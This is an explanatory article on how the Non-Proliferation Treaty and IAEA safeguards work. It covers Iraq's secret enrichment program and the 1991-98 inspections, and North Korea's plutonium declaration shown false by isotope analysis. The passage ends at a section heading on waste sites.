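# Defections from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran

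## What the treaty forbids and how compliance is checked

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in 1970. Almost every state now belongs to it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the number of members as 191. Other sources give 190 because they leave out North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and whose status the members have never settled. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons.

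Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran all worked in secret toward nuclear weapons, or the means to make them, while they were members of the treaty. UN inspectors disarmed Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons, Libya gave up its program, and Iran was still a member in November 2026, with a uranium stockpile that inspectors could not verify. Defection here means a member's secret work toward nuclear weapons, or its departure from the treaty in order to build them. The term describes what a government did, while official findings apply a different test, so the defections and the findings differ slightly.

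### The bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has eleven articles and divides its members into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state and cannot become a nuclear-weapon state later. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons.

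Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help other states make them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon parties promise not to receive, manufacture or otherwise acquire such weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon parties to accept safeguards, which are the accounting, cameras, seals and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Under the same article, exporters may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if the material comes under safeguards.

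In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states get two things. Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, if that use conforms to Articles I and II, and commits members to share equipment and know-how. Because it does not exclude any technology, most members read it as covering enrichment (raising the share of the isotope uranium-235) and reprocessing (separating plutonium from used reactor fuel), though the United States has at times denied that a right to enrich exists. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

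The exchange is lopsided because inspectors check the Article II promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, while the Article VI promise to negotiate on disarmament has no inspectors and no deadline. The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. At its close, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the nuclear-weapon states that they were wrong to expect the other members to keep their side of the exchange regardless of whether they kept their own. A dissatisfied member can lawfully withdraw under Article X on three months' notice.

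### Why inspectors count material

Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, recounts in the magazine Asterisk that the knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon spread early. The main obstacle has been getting highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Power reactors run on uranium with a few percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so it has to be created in reactor fuel and then separated out. Both routes require specialized plants. Inspectors can visit these plants and measure the material passing through them, which they can't do with a design on a hard drive.

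Inspectors measure nuclear material against a "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (20 percent or more uranium-235). For uranium below 20 percent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because that material would need further enrichment before use in an explosive.

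A second set of numbers estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into finished metal parts for a bomb:

| Starting material | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7 to 10 days |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same materials inside used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 percent | 3 to 12 months |

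These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. They determine how often inspections take place, since a yearly visit is little use for catching a step that takes ten days.

A bomb can be made with less than a significant quantity of nuclear material, as Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, although people often take that quantity for the minimum. The US Department of Energy, which makes different assumptions about the adversary, uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA adopted that figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections. The choice of threshold is therefore partly a budget decision, and a state could in principle divert enough material for a weapon while staying below it.

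### Declaring, measuring and balancing the books

The IAEA bases its agreement with each non-nuclear-weapon state on a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which sets out the ordinary procedure. The state sets up a national accounting system and sends the IAEA an initial report on all the nuclear material the agreement covers, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes the design of each plant. The IAEA uses these descriptions to mark out "material balance areas", zones small and well defined enough for someone to record everything that enters and leaves.

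After that the state reports each change in inventory, and from time to time the operator stops and takes a physical count. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own records. They make their own measurements, watch the operator take samples and keep duplicates for analysis. Between visits they rely on seals that show tampering and on surveillance equipment. Each period then closes with a piece of bookkeeping:

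*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + increases − decreases) − stock actually found*

Suppose a store opens the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 35 kg. Its records show 105 kg. If inspectors find 104.2 kg, then 0.8 kg is unaccounted for, and they must judge whether measurement error could explain it. That should be easy in a store of sealed items. In a plant that dissolves and processes material in bulk, some difference is normal, because scales and chemical assays are imperfect and residues stick in pipes. Under the model agreement, the IAEA therefore states the amount unaccounted for together with its limits of accuracy. At a plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 0.1 percent is 8 kg, a whole significant quantity, so seals and cameras matter most at plants where measurements are least conclusive.

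The stated aim of these checks is "timely detection" of any diversion of nuclear material, and deterrence through the risk of being caught. The drafters also sought to protect the inspected state. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must avoid hampering the state's economic and technological development, and must propose another inspector if the state objects to one.

### Correct but incomplete

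Accounting of this kind tests whether a declaration is correct, but is much weaker at testing whether it is complete. If a state reports ten tonnes of uranium and inspectors find ten tonnes, the books balance even if another tonne sits in an undeclared building.

The model safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in all peaceful activities, whether declared or not, and gives the IAEA both the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards apply to it. The agreement also provides for "special inspections" at additional locations when the state's information is inadequate. In practice, *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) describes such inspections as exceedingly rare, because requesting one is a political act and the procedure is vague. Inspectors also need a reason to ask about one building among thousands. Olli Heinonen, a former head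 of the IAEA's safeguards department, writes in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (UNIDIR, 2020) that finding a clandestine plant usually takes intelligence capabilities, which the IAEA lacks. The agency relies on satellite images, open publications and whatever information governments choose to share.

The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, concludes from the four cases and Syria that the greatest risk lies in what states conceal. The proposed remedy is the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites. Heinonen notes that none of the states whose breaches had reached the IAEA's governing board by 2020 had one in force at the time. This suggests that the protocol might have caught them but does not prove it, since a government with something to hide has good reason not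 to sign, and the protocol did not exist before 1997.

The wording of the IAEA's yearly conclusions reflects this distinction. If a state has only the basic agreement, the IAEA can conclude at most that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It can draw that conclusion about *all* of the state's nuclear material only if the state also has the protocol.

### From an anomaly to the Security Council

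When inspectors find a mismatch, such as a record that disagrees with what they saw or an unexplained event on a camera, they first treat it as a discrepancy. If it involves a significant quantity of nuclear material, it becomes a possible anomaly and goes to the IAEA's Director General. Refusals of access, unreported changes to a plant, and traces of undeclared material in a sample are also treated as possible anomalies and go to the Director General. The state can explain itself at each stage, which presumably resolves most cases.

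If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Director General reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, which decides whether to make a finding of non-compliance. Under the model safeguards agreement, the Board can act if the IAEA is unable to verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, even if it has not established that a bomb program exists. This puts much of the burden of proof on the state. The next step is a report to the UN Security Council. The IAEA's founding statute makes this report mandatory ("shall"), while the model agreement uses "may". According to UNIDIR, the Board has treated reporting as discretionary in practice.

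The IAEA cannot impose penalties that would stop a weapons program. It can cut off its own technical assistance, ask for the return of materials and equipment, and suspend a state's membership rights. Sanctions and the use of force are left to the Security Council, where each of the five nuclear-weapon states holds a veto, or to individual governments. Peh and Park therefore think critics are wrong to expect enforcement from a system meant to detect violations and report them. Their defense is fair, but detection deters only states that expect others to act on it.

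Findings of non-compliance are not purely technical. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, found that the handling of every case was politically controversial, which he considers inevitable when governments with different allegiances make the judgment. Since 2003 the IAEA's staff have not felt obliged to use the word "non-compliance" in their reports, leaving that judgment to the Board. After the Board's vote on Syria, a Carnegie Endowment commentary (2011) criticized delegations for having no common understanding of the term, and said many let unrelated politics decide their position.

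### The findings, and why four cases

The Board has found six states in non-compliance, two of them more than once.

| State | Year of finding | What lay behind it | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Secret enrichment work | July 1991 |
| Romania | 1992 | Undeclared separation of plutonium | 1992, for information |
| North Korea | 1993, again in 2003 | A disputed plutonium declaration, later the loss of inspection | April 1993 and February 2003 |
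| Libya | 2004 | A secret enrichment program | 2004, for information |
| Iran | 2005, again in 2025 | Undeclared material and activities | February 2006, on the first finding |
| Syria | 2011 | An undeclared reactor | June 2011 |

Security Council Report, an organization that tracks the Council's work, lists the referrals of Iraq, North Korea and Iran among the times the Council took up a suspected weapons program. The IAEA Board also considered undeclared experiments by South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005, but made no formal finding against either country. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt asked why the Board had not reported these two cases to the Council and urged the Board to define non-compliance.

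A study of defection can leave out Romania fairly easily. Its breach dated from the dictatorship of Nicolae Ceaușescu, involved a laboratory-scale amount of plutonium, and came to light because the government that replaced him invited inspectors in. Syria is harder to leave out, because a hidden reactor suited to making plutonium very probably meets the definition of defection, and any count of defections should include it. But an air strike destroyed the building in 2007, before inspectors had seen it, and Syria long refused to discuss the evidence, so there is little record of how the program worked or what its leaders wanted. Iraq, North Korea, Libya and Iran left long records of inspection, bargaining and punishment, and their cases ended in four different ways.

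### Breach, weapon-seeking and latency

A state breaks its safeguards agreement when it fails to report material or activities that it had to report, whatever its motive. Seeking a weapon violates Article II of the treaty, but no body has the job of ruling on that, and the IAEA can judge only compliance with the safeguards agreement. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance with its agreement in 2005, but Kerr (2013) wrote in *Iran's Nuclear Program*, a report for the US Congress, that the IAEA had still not stated definitively that Iran had pursued nuclear weapons. A state can also seek a weapon without its material accounts showing it, since design work and tests that use no nuclear material do not appear there.

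Latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly without having done so, breaks neither rule. Robichaud estimates that about two dozen countries keep some latency as a hedge, and argues that a state can come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon while meeting its obligations. That probably overstates what the treaty allows. Article II forbids manufacturing nuclear weapons, and although the treaty never defines "manufacture", a government machining bomb parts would struggle to argue that it was doing anything else. But he is right about nuclear material. A state may enrich uranium in an inspected plant and stockpile it, as long as it reports all of it, even if it built the plant to have a bomb within reach.

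## Iraq: a secret program beside inspected sites

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and placed its declared reactors and nuclear stores at Tuwaitha, its main research center near Baghdad, under IAEA safeguards. Inspectors visited twice a year, and foreign governments generally believed that Iraq was meeting its obligations. But during the 1980s Iraq built a large secret program to make highly enriched uranium for weapons. Outsiders learned how large the program was only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to open the whole country to inspection.

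### The strike on Osirak

In 1976 Iraq bought a research reactor, known abroad as Osirak, from France. Iraq had wanted a type that could yield plutonium for several warheads a year, but France would not supply it. Saddam Hussein, then vice president, had said publicly in 1975 that the purchase was the first real step toward "an Arab atomic weapon". On 7 June 1981, before the reactor had started up, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed it.

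Most governments condemned the raid, but it later became the standard example of a preventive attack that worked. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq's program by up to 15 years. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), argued that it did not substantially delay the program.

Reiter starts with the reactor, which was a poor source of plutonium. The CIA put its possible output at about 1 kg a year, Iraqi scientists at 2 kg, French estimates at 4 kg and Israeli ones at 8 kg. Since the IAEA's significant quantity is 8 kg, Iraq would have needed between one and eight years to collect that much, and Reiter thinks somebody would have noticed. French technicians worked at the reactor continuously and filed daily reports, and IAEA inspectors would have come as often as every two weeks. France could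 also have stopped production by withholding fuel.

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defense of the raid the best argued. Tamsett points out that Iraq had no bomb by 1991, and argues that losing the reactor pushed it from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it met problems it could not solve. Reiter replies that inspectors and the French had already blocked Iraq's route to plutonium through Osirak. He adds that Iraqi scientists were still struggling with weapon design in 1991, which would have delayed a plutonium bomb too.

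Iraqi sources that became available after 2003 support a mixed verdict on the Osirak attack. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. Braut-Hegghammer found Iraq's effort before the raid "directionless and disorganized", a judgment that Bennett Ramberg, a former US official, quotes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq meant Osirak to build up know-how for a later, uninspected reactor and did not expect it to supply the plutonium for a bomb.

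Whether a weapons program existed before June 1981 depends partly on what counts as a program. Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons, and Iraqi scientists had begun to look into enrichment before the raid. Reiter also reports that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a bomb in December 1979, but that story comes from Khidhir Hamza, a former Iraqi nuclear official whose reliability other participants dispute. The raid seems to have added priority, money and organization to an ambition that clearly already existed.

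US analysts said much the same at the time. In August 1981 the State Department's intelligence branch called the setback temporary and warned that the raid might have heightened Iraq's interest in a bomb, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021). The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) called the setback significant but said it had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. The raid may well have delayed Iraq somewhat, but it ended work that French technicians and inspectors were watching, and Iraq replaced it with work hidden from outsiders.

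### A program built to stay out of sight

Saddam had jailed Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, but brought him back in September 1981 to work on the program, which Jafar eventually ran. By Reiter's account, Jafar persuaded Saddam not to leave the treaty by arguing that leaving would confirm their enemies' suspicions and that it was "better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then keep verifying that Osirak was in ruins, which made Iraq look harmless.

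*Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) draws on Iraqi documents, interviews and Albright's own part in the later inspections. Iraq formally decided on enrichment in late 1981 and set up an Office of Studies and Development under Jafar. In 1987 one research group split off and moved to Rashdiya, on the edge of Baghdad, partly because its leader, Mahdi Obeidi, did not get on with Jafar. Late in 1988 almost the whole program came under Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who headed the ministry for military industry. Much of the work was code-named Petrochemical Project 3.

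Iraq tried at least five ways of enriching uranium: electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion, gas centrifuges, chemical enrichment and lasers. It made the most progress with electromagnetic separation, which the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Iraq hired a Yugoslav firm to build a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began building a copy at Ash Sharqat on its own. German experts gave the centrifuge group extensive help from 1988 to 1990, which Albright considers the key to that group's progress. Iraq also planned a secret reactor to produce plutonium but never built it.

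The program's size is uncertain. Reiter writes that it grew after the raid from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. In 1993 the CIA gave a similar number of scientists and technicians. The cost is less certain, and Albright says only that the enrichment work cost more than $1 billion. Iraq later said that it had formally decided in 1988 to build weapons and had wanted the first by the summer of 1991. By August 1990 Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule.

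### What the inspectors could see

At Tuwaitha, inspectors had access to two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Thorne (1992) recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that these took up not much more than a quarter of the site. Journalists had speculated for years about the rest, but the IAEA had no hard information about it, and national governments held what little existed.

Material accounting could not reveal Iraq's secret work, because Iraq had never reported the material it set aside for it. It had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported natural uranium, some bought from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and some recovered from phosphate ore during fertilizer production.

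In one breach, Iraqi scientists secretly separated plutonium from material irradiated in an inspected reactor at Tuwaitha. Thorne gives the total as six grams, while *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' digest of IAEA reports, gives five. Either figure is less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, far below the amount safeguards aimed to detect.

National intelligence services did little better. In November 1990 US agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a weapon before the late 1990s, because they had detected no formal, coordinated program. The *Case Study* (2005) by the WMD Commission, a US presidential commission on intelligence failures, describes the agencies' surprise when they learned after the war how many enrichment methods Iraq had been pursuing.

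### The crash plan of 1990

When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its own plants had produced no usable bomb material. In mid-August the leadership ordered its scientists to make a bomb within six months from the country's highly enriched reactor fuel, which foreign suppliers had provided and IAEA inspectors regularly counted.

Because the plan relied on declared material, ordinary inspection could have exposed it, but inspectors came only twice a year. By the IAEA's own conversion times, a fully prepared state could have turned the fuel into bomb parts between two visits. Iraq was not fully prepared and was several months behind when Allied bombing stopped the work in January 1991. Albright judges that it would have been unlikely to finish a device before the summer or the end of that year. A warhead small enough for its missiles would have taken much longer.

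The enrichment plants would also have needed more time. Jafar estimated in 1990 that centrifuges would provide enough uranium for one bomb by 1993 or 1994, and Albright estimated that centrifuges and electromagnetic separation together would provide enough for two by 1995. According to the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program*, Iraq would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. All these dates depend on the plants working as planned, and Tarmiya did not. Braut-Hegghammer writes that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by 1991. That seems right for its knowledge and equipment, but inspectors found no sign that Iraq had ever made more than a few grams of weapon-usable material.

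### Disarmament by inspection, 1991 to 1998

On 3 April 1991 the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare all its weapon-usable nuclear material and everything connected with making it. The IAEA was to immediately inspect both declared and undeclared sites, and to destroy, remove or disable what it found. A new UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) took on chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA set up an Action Team of a leader, three senior professionals and two clerks to run the nuclear inspections.

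In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any weapon-usable nuclear material. Inspectors arrived in mid-May and soon located most of the reactor fuel, some of which Iraqi staff had buried in farmland during the bombing. They found no proof of enrichment, but at Tuwaitha someone seemed to have done further damage to several buildings after the air raids and scattered debris to hide evidence. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far larger than such a factory would need.

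Intelligence from governments then guided the search. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs just after the first team had left, and veterans of the American wartime program studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. The discs were magnets for enriching uranium by electromagnetic separation. In late June Iraqi officials kept the second team out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The team arrived at the next camp unannounced. During an argument at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two colleagues chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. On 7 July, under pressure from the Security Council to explain, Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods.

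Iraq still denied any work on the weapon itself. In September the sixth inspection team, again acting on intelligence, entered two buildings in central Baghdad and seized many documents. Iraqi officials took most of them back for about six hours and later said they had removed the ones on weapon design. From 24 to 28 September they held the team in a parking lot, with television cameras present, because the inspectors refused to hand over the documents they still had. The papers the team kept included a progress report on weapon development. In October Iraq acknowledged the weapon research and admitted that it had built a large complex at Al Atheer partly to support it.

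Inspectors finished most of the destruction by November 1992. They blew up more than 50,000 square meters of buildings and destroyed or disabled over 1,900 pieces of equipment. The last of the known weapon-usable material left the country in February 1994. By August 1994, the IAEA was running a permanent monitoring system, with unannounced visits and tests of air, water and vegetation.

The crash plan remained hidden until Hussein Kamel fled Iraq in August 1995. Iraq, presumably expecting him to talk, handed over more than 500,000 pages of documents and enough carbon fiber for over 1,000 centrifuges. It blamed Kamel for the concealment and claimed he had acted without the government's knowledge. By then, the inspectors had spent four years in Iraq with powers that no safeguards agreement grants. They had destroyed the plants they knew about, but their biggest discoveries came from foreign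 intelligence and a defector, with very little help from material accounting.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

Resolution 687 gave the IAEA powers over only one defeated country, Iraq. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives it milder versions of some of those powers in any state that accepts the protocol. The Stimson Center names wider declarations, short-notice inspections and environmental sampling at undeclared sites as the main gains.

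| | Basic safeguards agreement | With the protocol | What it could have meant in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, makers of key equipment, and every building on a nuclear site | Iraq would have had to describe the rest of Tuwaitha, or lie about it |
| Access | Routine visits to agreed points in declared plants | Any place on a nuclear site, on 24 hours' notice, or two hours during an inspection there | Inspectors could have asked to enter the neighboring buildings |
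| Sampling | Mainly at declared plants | Also at other places that the IAEA selects | Samples from Tarmiya might have shown traces of uranium work |

The Additional Protocol would have helped most at Tuwaitha, where inspectors were already present and could see the buildings they were not entering. It would have helped less at Tarmiya, because Iraq was unlikely to have declared the site and the IAEA would have needed a reason to single it out from the country's other factories. Most treaty members now have a protocol in force, but inspectors working under it cannot destroy buildings or count on a Security Council deadline when they are refused entry.

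### Searching for a program that had ended

The IAEA (1997) told the Security Council that more than 40 joint inspections with UNSCOM, at sites capable of forbidden work, had found no sign of such work. The agency withdrew its inspectors on 16 December 1998, when military action against Iraq was imminent. It reported that by then it had formed a coherent picture of Iraq's nuclear program and had dismantled the program.

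The agency's reports, as FAS summarizes them, distinguish between finding "no indication" of forbidden items and establishing that none existed. Documents and small components are easy to hide, and thousands of experienced people still lived in Iraq. The government had also destroyed equipment and papers on its own, without a convincing explanation, so inspectors could not account for everything it had once owned.

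After 1998, US agencies assumed that Iraq wanted to restart its nuclear program and had the opportunity to do so, though at the end of 2000 they had no firm evidence that it had restarted. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were probably for artillery rockets, and the State Department's analysts agreed. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

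The CIA's view prevailed. In October 2002 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint assessment, stated with moderate confidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear program and could have a weapon within the decade. Only the State Department's analysts dissented from that conclusion. The Department of Energy still rejected the argument about the tubes but accepted the conclusion on other grounds, including reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. US agencies recognized months later that some of those reports were based on forged documents. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq in the fall of 2002 and also concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

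The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, judged that Iraq had not worked on nuclear weapon design since 1991. It also found that enrichment work had ended that year and that Iraq's ability to restart it had steadily decayed, although Saddam remained interested in restarting it once sanctions were lifted. The tubes were for rockets, and their unusually strict specifications, which had looked suspicious, came partly from engineers who tightened the requirements because they feared blame for inaccurate rockets.

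The surprise of 1991 had made analysts too suspicious of Iraq. The WMD Commission found that they began with a reasonable hypothesis, that a government with Iraq's record was probably still hiding something, but came to presume it was true. They then in effect demanded proof that Iraq had no weapons, and treated contrary evidence as further deception. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely cover story. By 2002 analysts worried that "they may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991". Outside experts shared this fear. Albright, revising his history that October, wrote of deep concern that Iraq was making steady progress toward a bomb.

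The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but this finding does not cover how political leaders used those judgments. It also doubted that better spying could have settled the matter, because only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to stop. It faulted the agencies most for failing to tell policymakers how thin their evidence was.

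Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, had advantages that no treaty inspector has had, including an occupied country to search, captured archives and officials in custody. He told the US Senate in October 2004 that he had found no evidence of a restarted nuclear program. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reported him saying that he did not believe Iraq had any stocks of unconventional weapons of any kind left, but that he still could not answer every question about them definitively.

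## North Korea: a false plutonium declaration and how it was caught

The IAEA began checking North Korea's nuclear declaration in May 1992, a year after its teams first entered Iraq. North Korea had reported about 90 grams of separated plutonium, but by July laboratory results were casting doubt on the report. Intelligence had guided most of the search in Iraq, whereas in North Korea the inspectors first became suspicious because of their own measurements. Satellite pictures then suggested where to look.

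### Joining the treaty to get a power plant

North Korea had run a Soviet-supplied research reactor since the 1960s. The IAEA had safeguarded it since 1977 because the Soviets wanted it inspected (Carrel-Billiard and Wing 2010). In 1980 North Korea began building a second reactor on its own at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of Pyongyang. The new reactor was of a type that Britain and France had developed in the 1950s to make both electricity and plutonium for weapons. US intelligence discovered the project within a few years, and Western governments grew concerned.

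North Korea also wanted a large nuclear power plant, and the Soviet Union made treaty membership a condition of supplying one. North Korea joined on 12 December 1985. It missed the eighteen-month deadline for concluding a safeguards agreement, then missed a second deadline after an eighteen-month extension. The Yongbyon reactor started up in 1986 with no inspectors present.

Radchenko (2015), in *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis*, describes North Korea as trying to get as much as possible in return for complying with the treaty. It insisted that inspectors also visit US bases in South Korea, where the United States then kept nuclear weapons. Radchenko thinks this demand was not unreasonable, but Washington and Moscow both replied that the treaty obligation did not depend on it. Meanwhile, North Korea was losing the protection of its main ally, the Soviet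 Union. When Moscow decided to recognize South Korea in 1990, the North Korean foreign minister told his Soviet counterpart that his country would now focus on acquiring its own nuclear deterrent and would leave the treaty.

In September 1991 a Russian deputy foreign minister threatened to stop work on the power plant, end military cooperation and possibly cut off oil. The United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea late that year. In January 1992 the two Koreas signed a declaration renouncing nuclear weapons, reprocessing and enrichment, and ten days later North Korea signed its safeguards agreement. The agreement took effect on 10 April, more than six years after North Korea had joined the treaty.

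### What the samples showed

North Korea's initial report, filed on 4 May 1992, stated that technicians had separated plutonium only once at Yongbyon, in the spring of 1990, using damaged fuel rods from the small reactor. They had done so in the "Radiochemical Laboratory", an unfinished building 180 meters long and six stories high. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's Director General, visited that month and said he would have no doubt about calling it a reprocessing plant if it were complete.

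Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste. They also wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle freshly purified plutonium. Laboratories in the United States, Austria and elsewhere in Europe analyzed the samples. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994) sets out three results that did not fit the declaration.

The dates came from a kind of clock in the material. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into another element, americium-241, with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Purifying the plutonium removes the americium, which sets the clock to zero. From then on the americium builds up again at a known rate. If *t* is the number of years since purification:

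*americium-241 ÷ remaining plutonium-241 = 2^(t/14.3) − 1*

One year after separation, plutonium contains about 5 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241. The ratio rises to about 10 per 100 after two years and about 16 after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in the spring of 1990, all the residue in the glove boxes should have been about two years old. The IAEA's analyses instead indicated separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

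Another test compared the declared plutonium with the declared waste. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the larger the share of plutonium-240 in its plutonium. Separated plutonium and the traces left in the waste should therefore have the same share if they came from the same rods, but the shares differed. Blix, in a briefing to the Security Council published by the IAEA (1993), compared the two materials to gloves from different pairs. The mismatch meant that there was undeclared waste matching the declared plutonium, and undeclared plutonium matching the declared waste.

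The isotopes also indicated that the fuel had received more irradiation than North Korea claimed, which meant that it had contained more plutonium.

North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the reactor had irradiated its fuel unevenly. In a paper circulated by the United Nations (1995) for the treaty's review conference, it complained that Blix had treated unconfirmed inconsistencies as established fact. Some US and IAEA officials accepted that mixed waste and uneven irradiation might explain a few of the mismatches, but these could not explain the glove-box measurements. North Korea also supplied few operating records to support its claims.

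### Grams or kilograms

The tests showed that the declaration was very probably false, but not how much plutonium was undeclared, because a gram and a kilogram of plutonium separated on the same day have the same ratio of americium to plutonium-241. IAEA inspectors considered two explanations. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the old research reactor than it had declared, which would have yielded at most a few tens of extra grams. Or it might have secretly removed fuel from the newer reactor and separated several kilograms.

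The case that North Korea had kilograms of plutonium rested on intelligence that the newer reactor had shut down for about 70 days in 1989. Albright estimated that this was long enough to unload half to all of the core, or 25 to 50 tonnes of fuel. The isotopes in the samples implied about 0.27 to 0.30 kg of plutonium per tonne, so that much fuel would have held between 7 and 14 kg. After losses in processing, North Korea might have had 6 to 13 kg.

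| Plutonium | Amount | Compared with the 8 kg significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Declared as separated in 1990 | about 0.09 kg | about 1 percent |
| Extra, if it came from the research reactor | a few tens of grams at most | less than 1 percent |
| In fuel possibly unloaded in 1989 | 7 to 14 kg | 0.9 to 1.8 times |
| Possibly separated from that fuel | 6 to 13 kg | 0.8 to 1.6 times |
| In fuel unloaded in 1994 | 17 to 33 kg | 2 to 4 times |

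Even the declared figure is second-hand. The US General Accounting Office, which audits programs for Congress, attributed it to "unverified public accounts" in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998).

The larger estimates are much less certain, because nobody outside North Korea knew whether any fuel had left the reactor in 1989. Albright's range depends heavily on whether North Korea had one or two unloading machines at the time. An IAEA official told him that a second, faster machine had arrived only weeks before the 1994 unloading, which favors the lower end. He also warned that official estimates might be high because nobody wanted to underestimate the danger. The CIA judged that North Korea might have enough plutonium for one or two weapons. Kerr, in *Deconstructed*, cites a reported CIA figure of about 12 kg. The State Department's intelligence branch disagreed with the CIA's judgment, as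 it later would on Iraq.

In 2008 North Korea handed over thousands of pages of reactor records. Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, reports that a first review found no evidence of secret plutonium extraction before 1992. Albright, who had published the larger estimates, now said that the records did not support the CIA's claim and would have been tremendously difficult to forge. Lewis still saw reason for suspicion in the number of anomalies, the 1989 shutdown and North Korea's efforts to hide waste. It is therefore quite possible that North Korea lied about only grams of plutonium, which would still have breached its safeguards agreement but would not have been enough for a bomb.

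### The two waste sites

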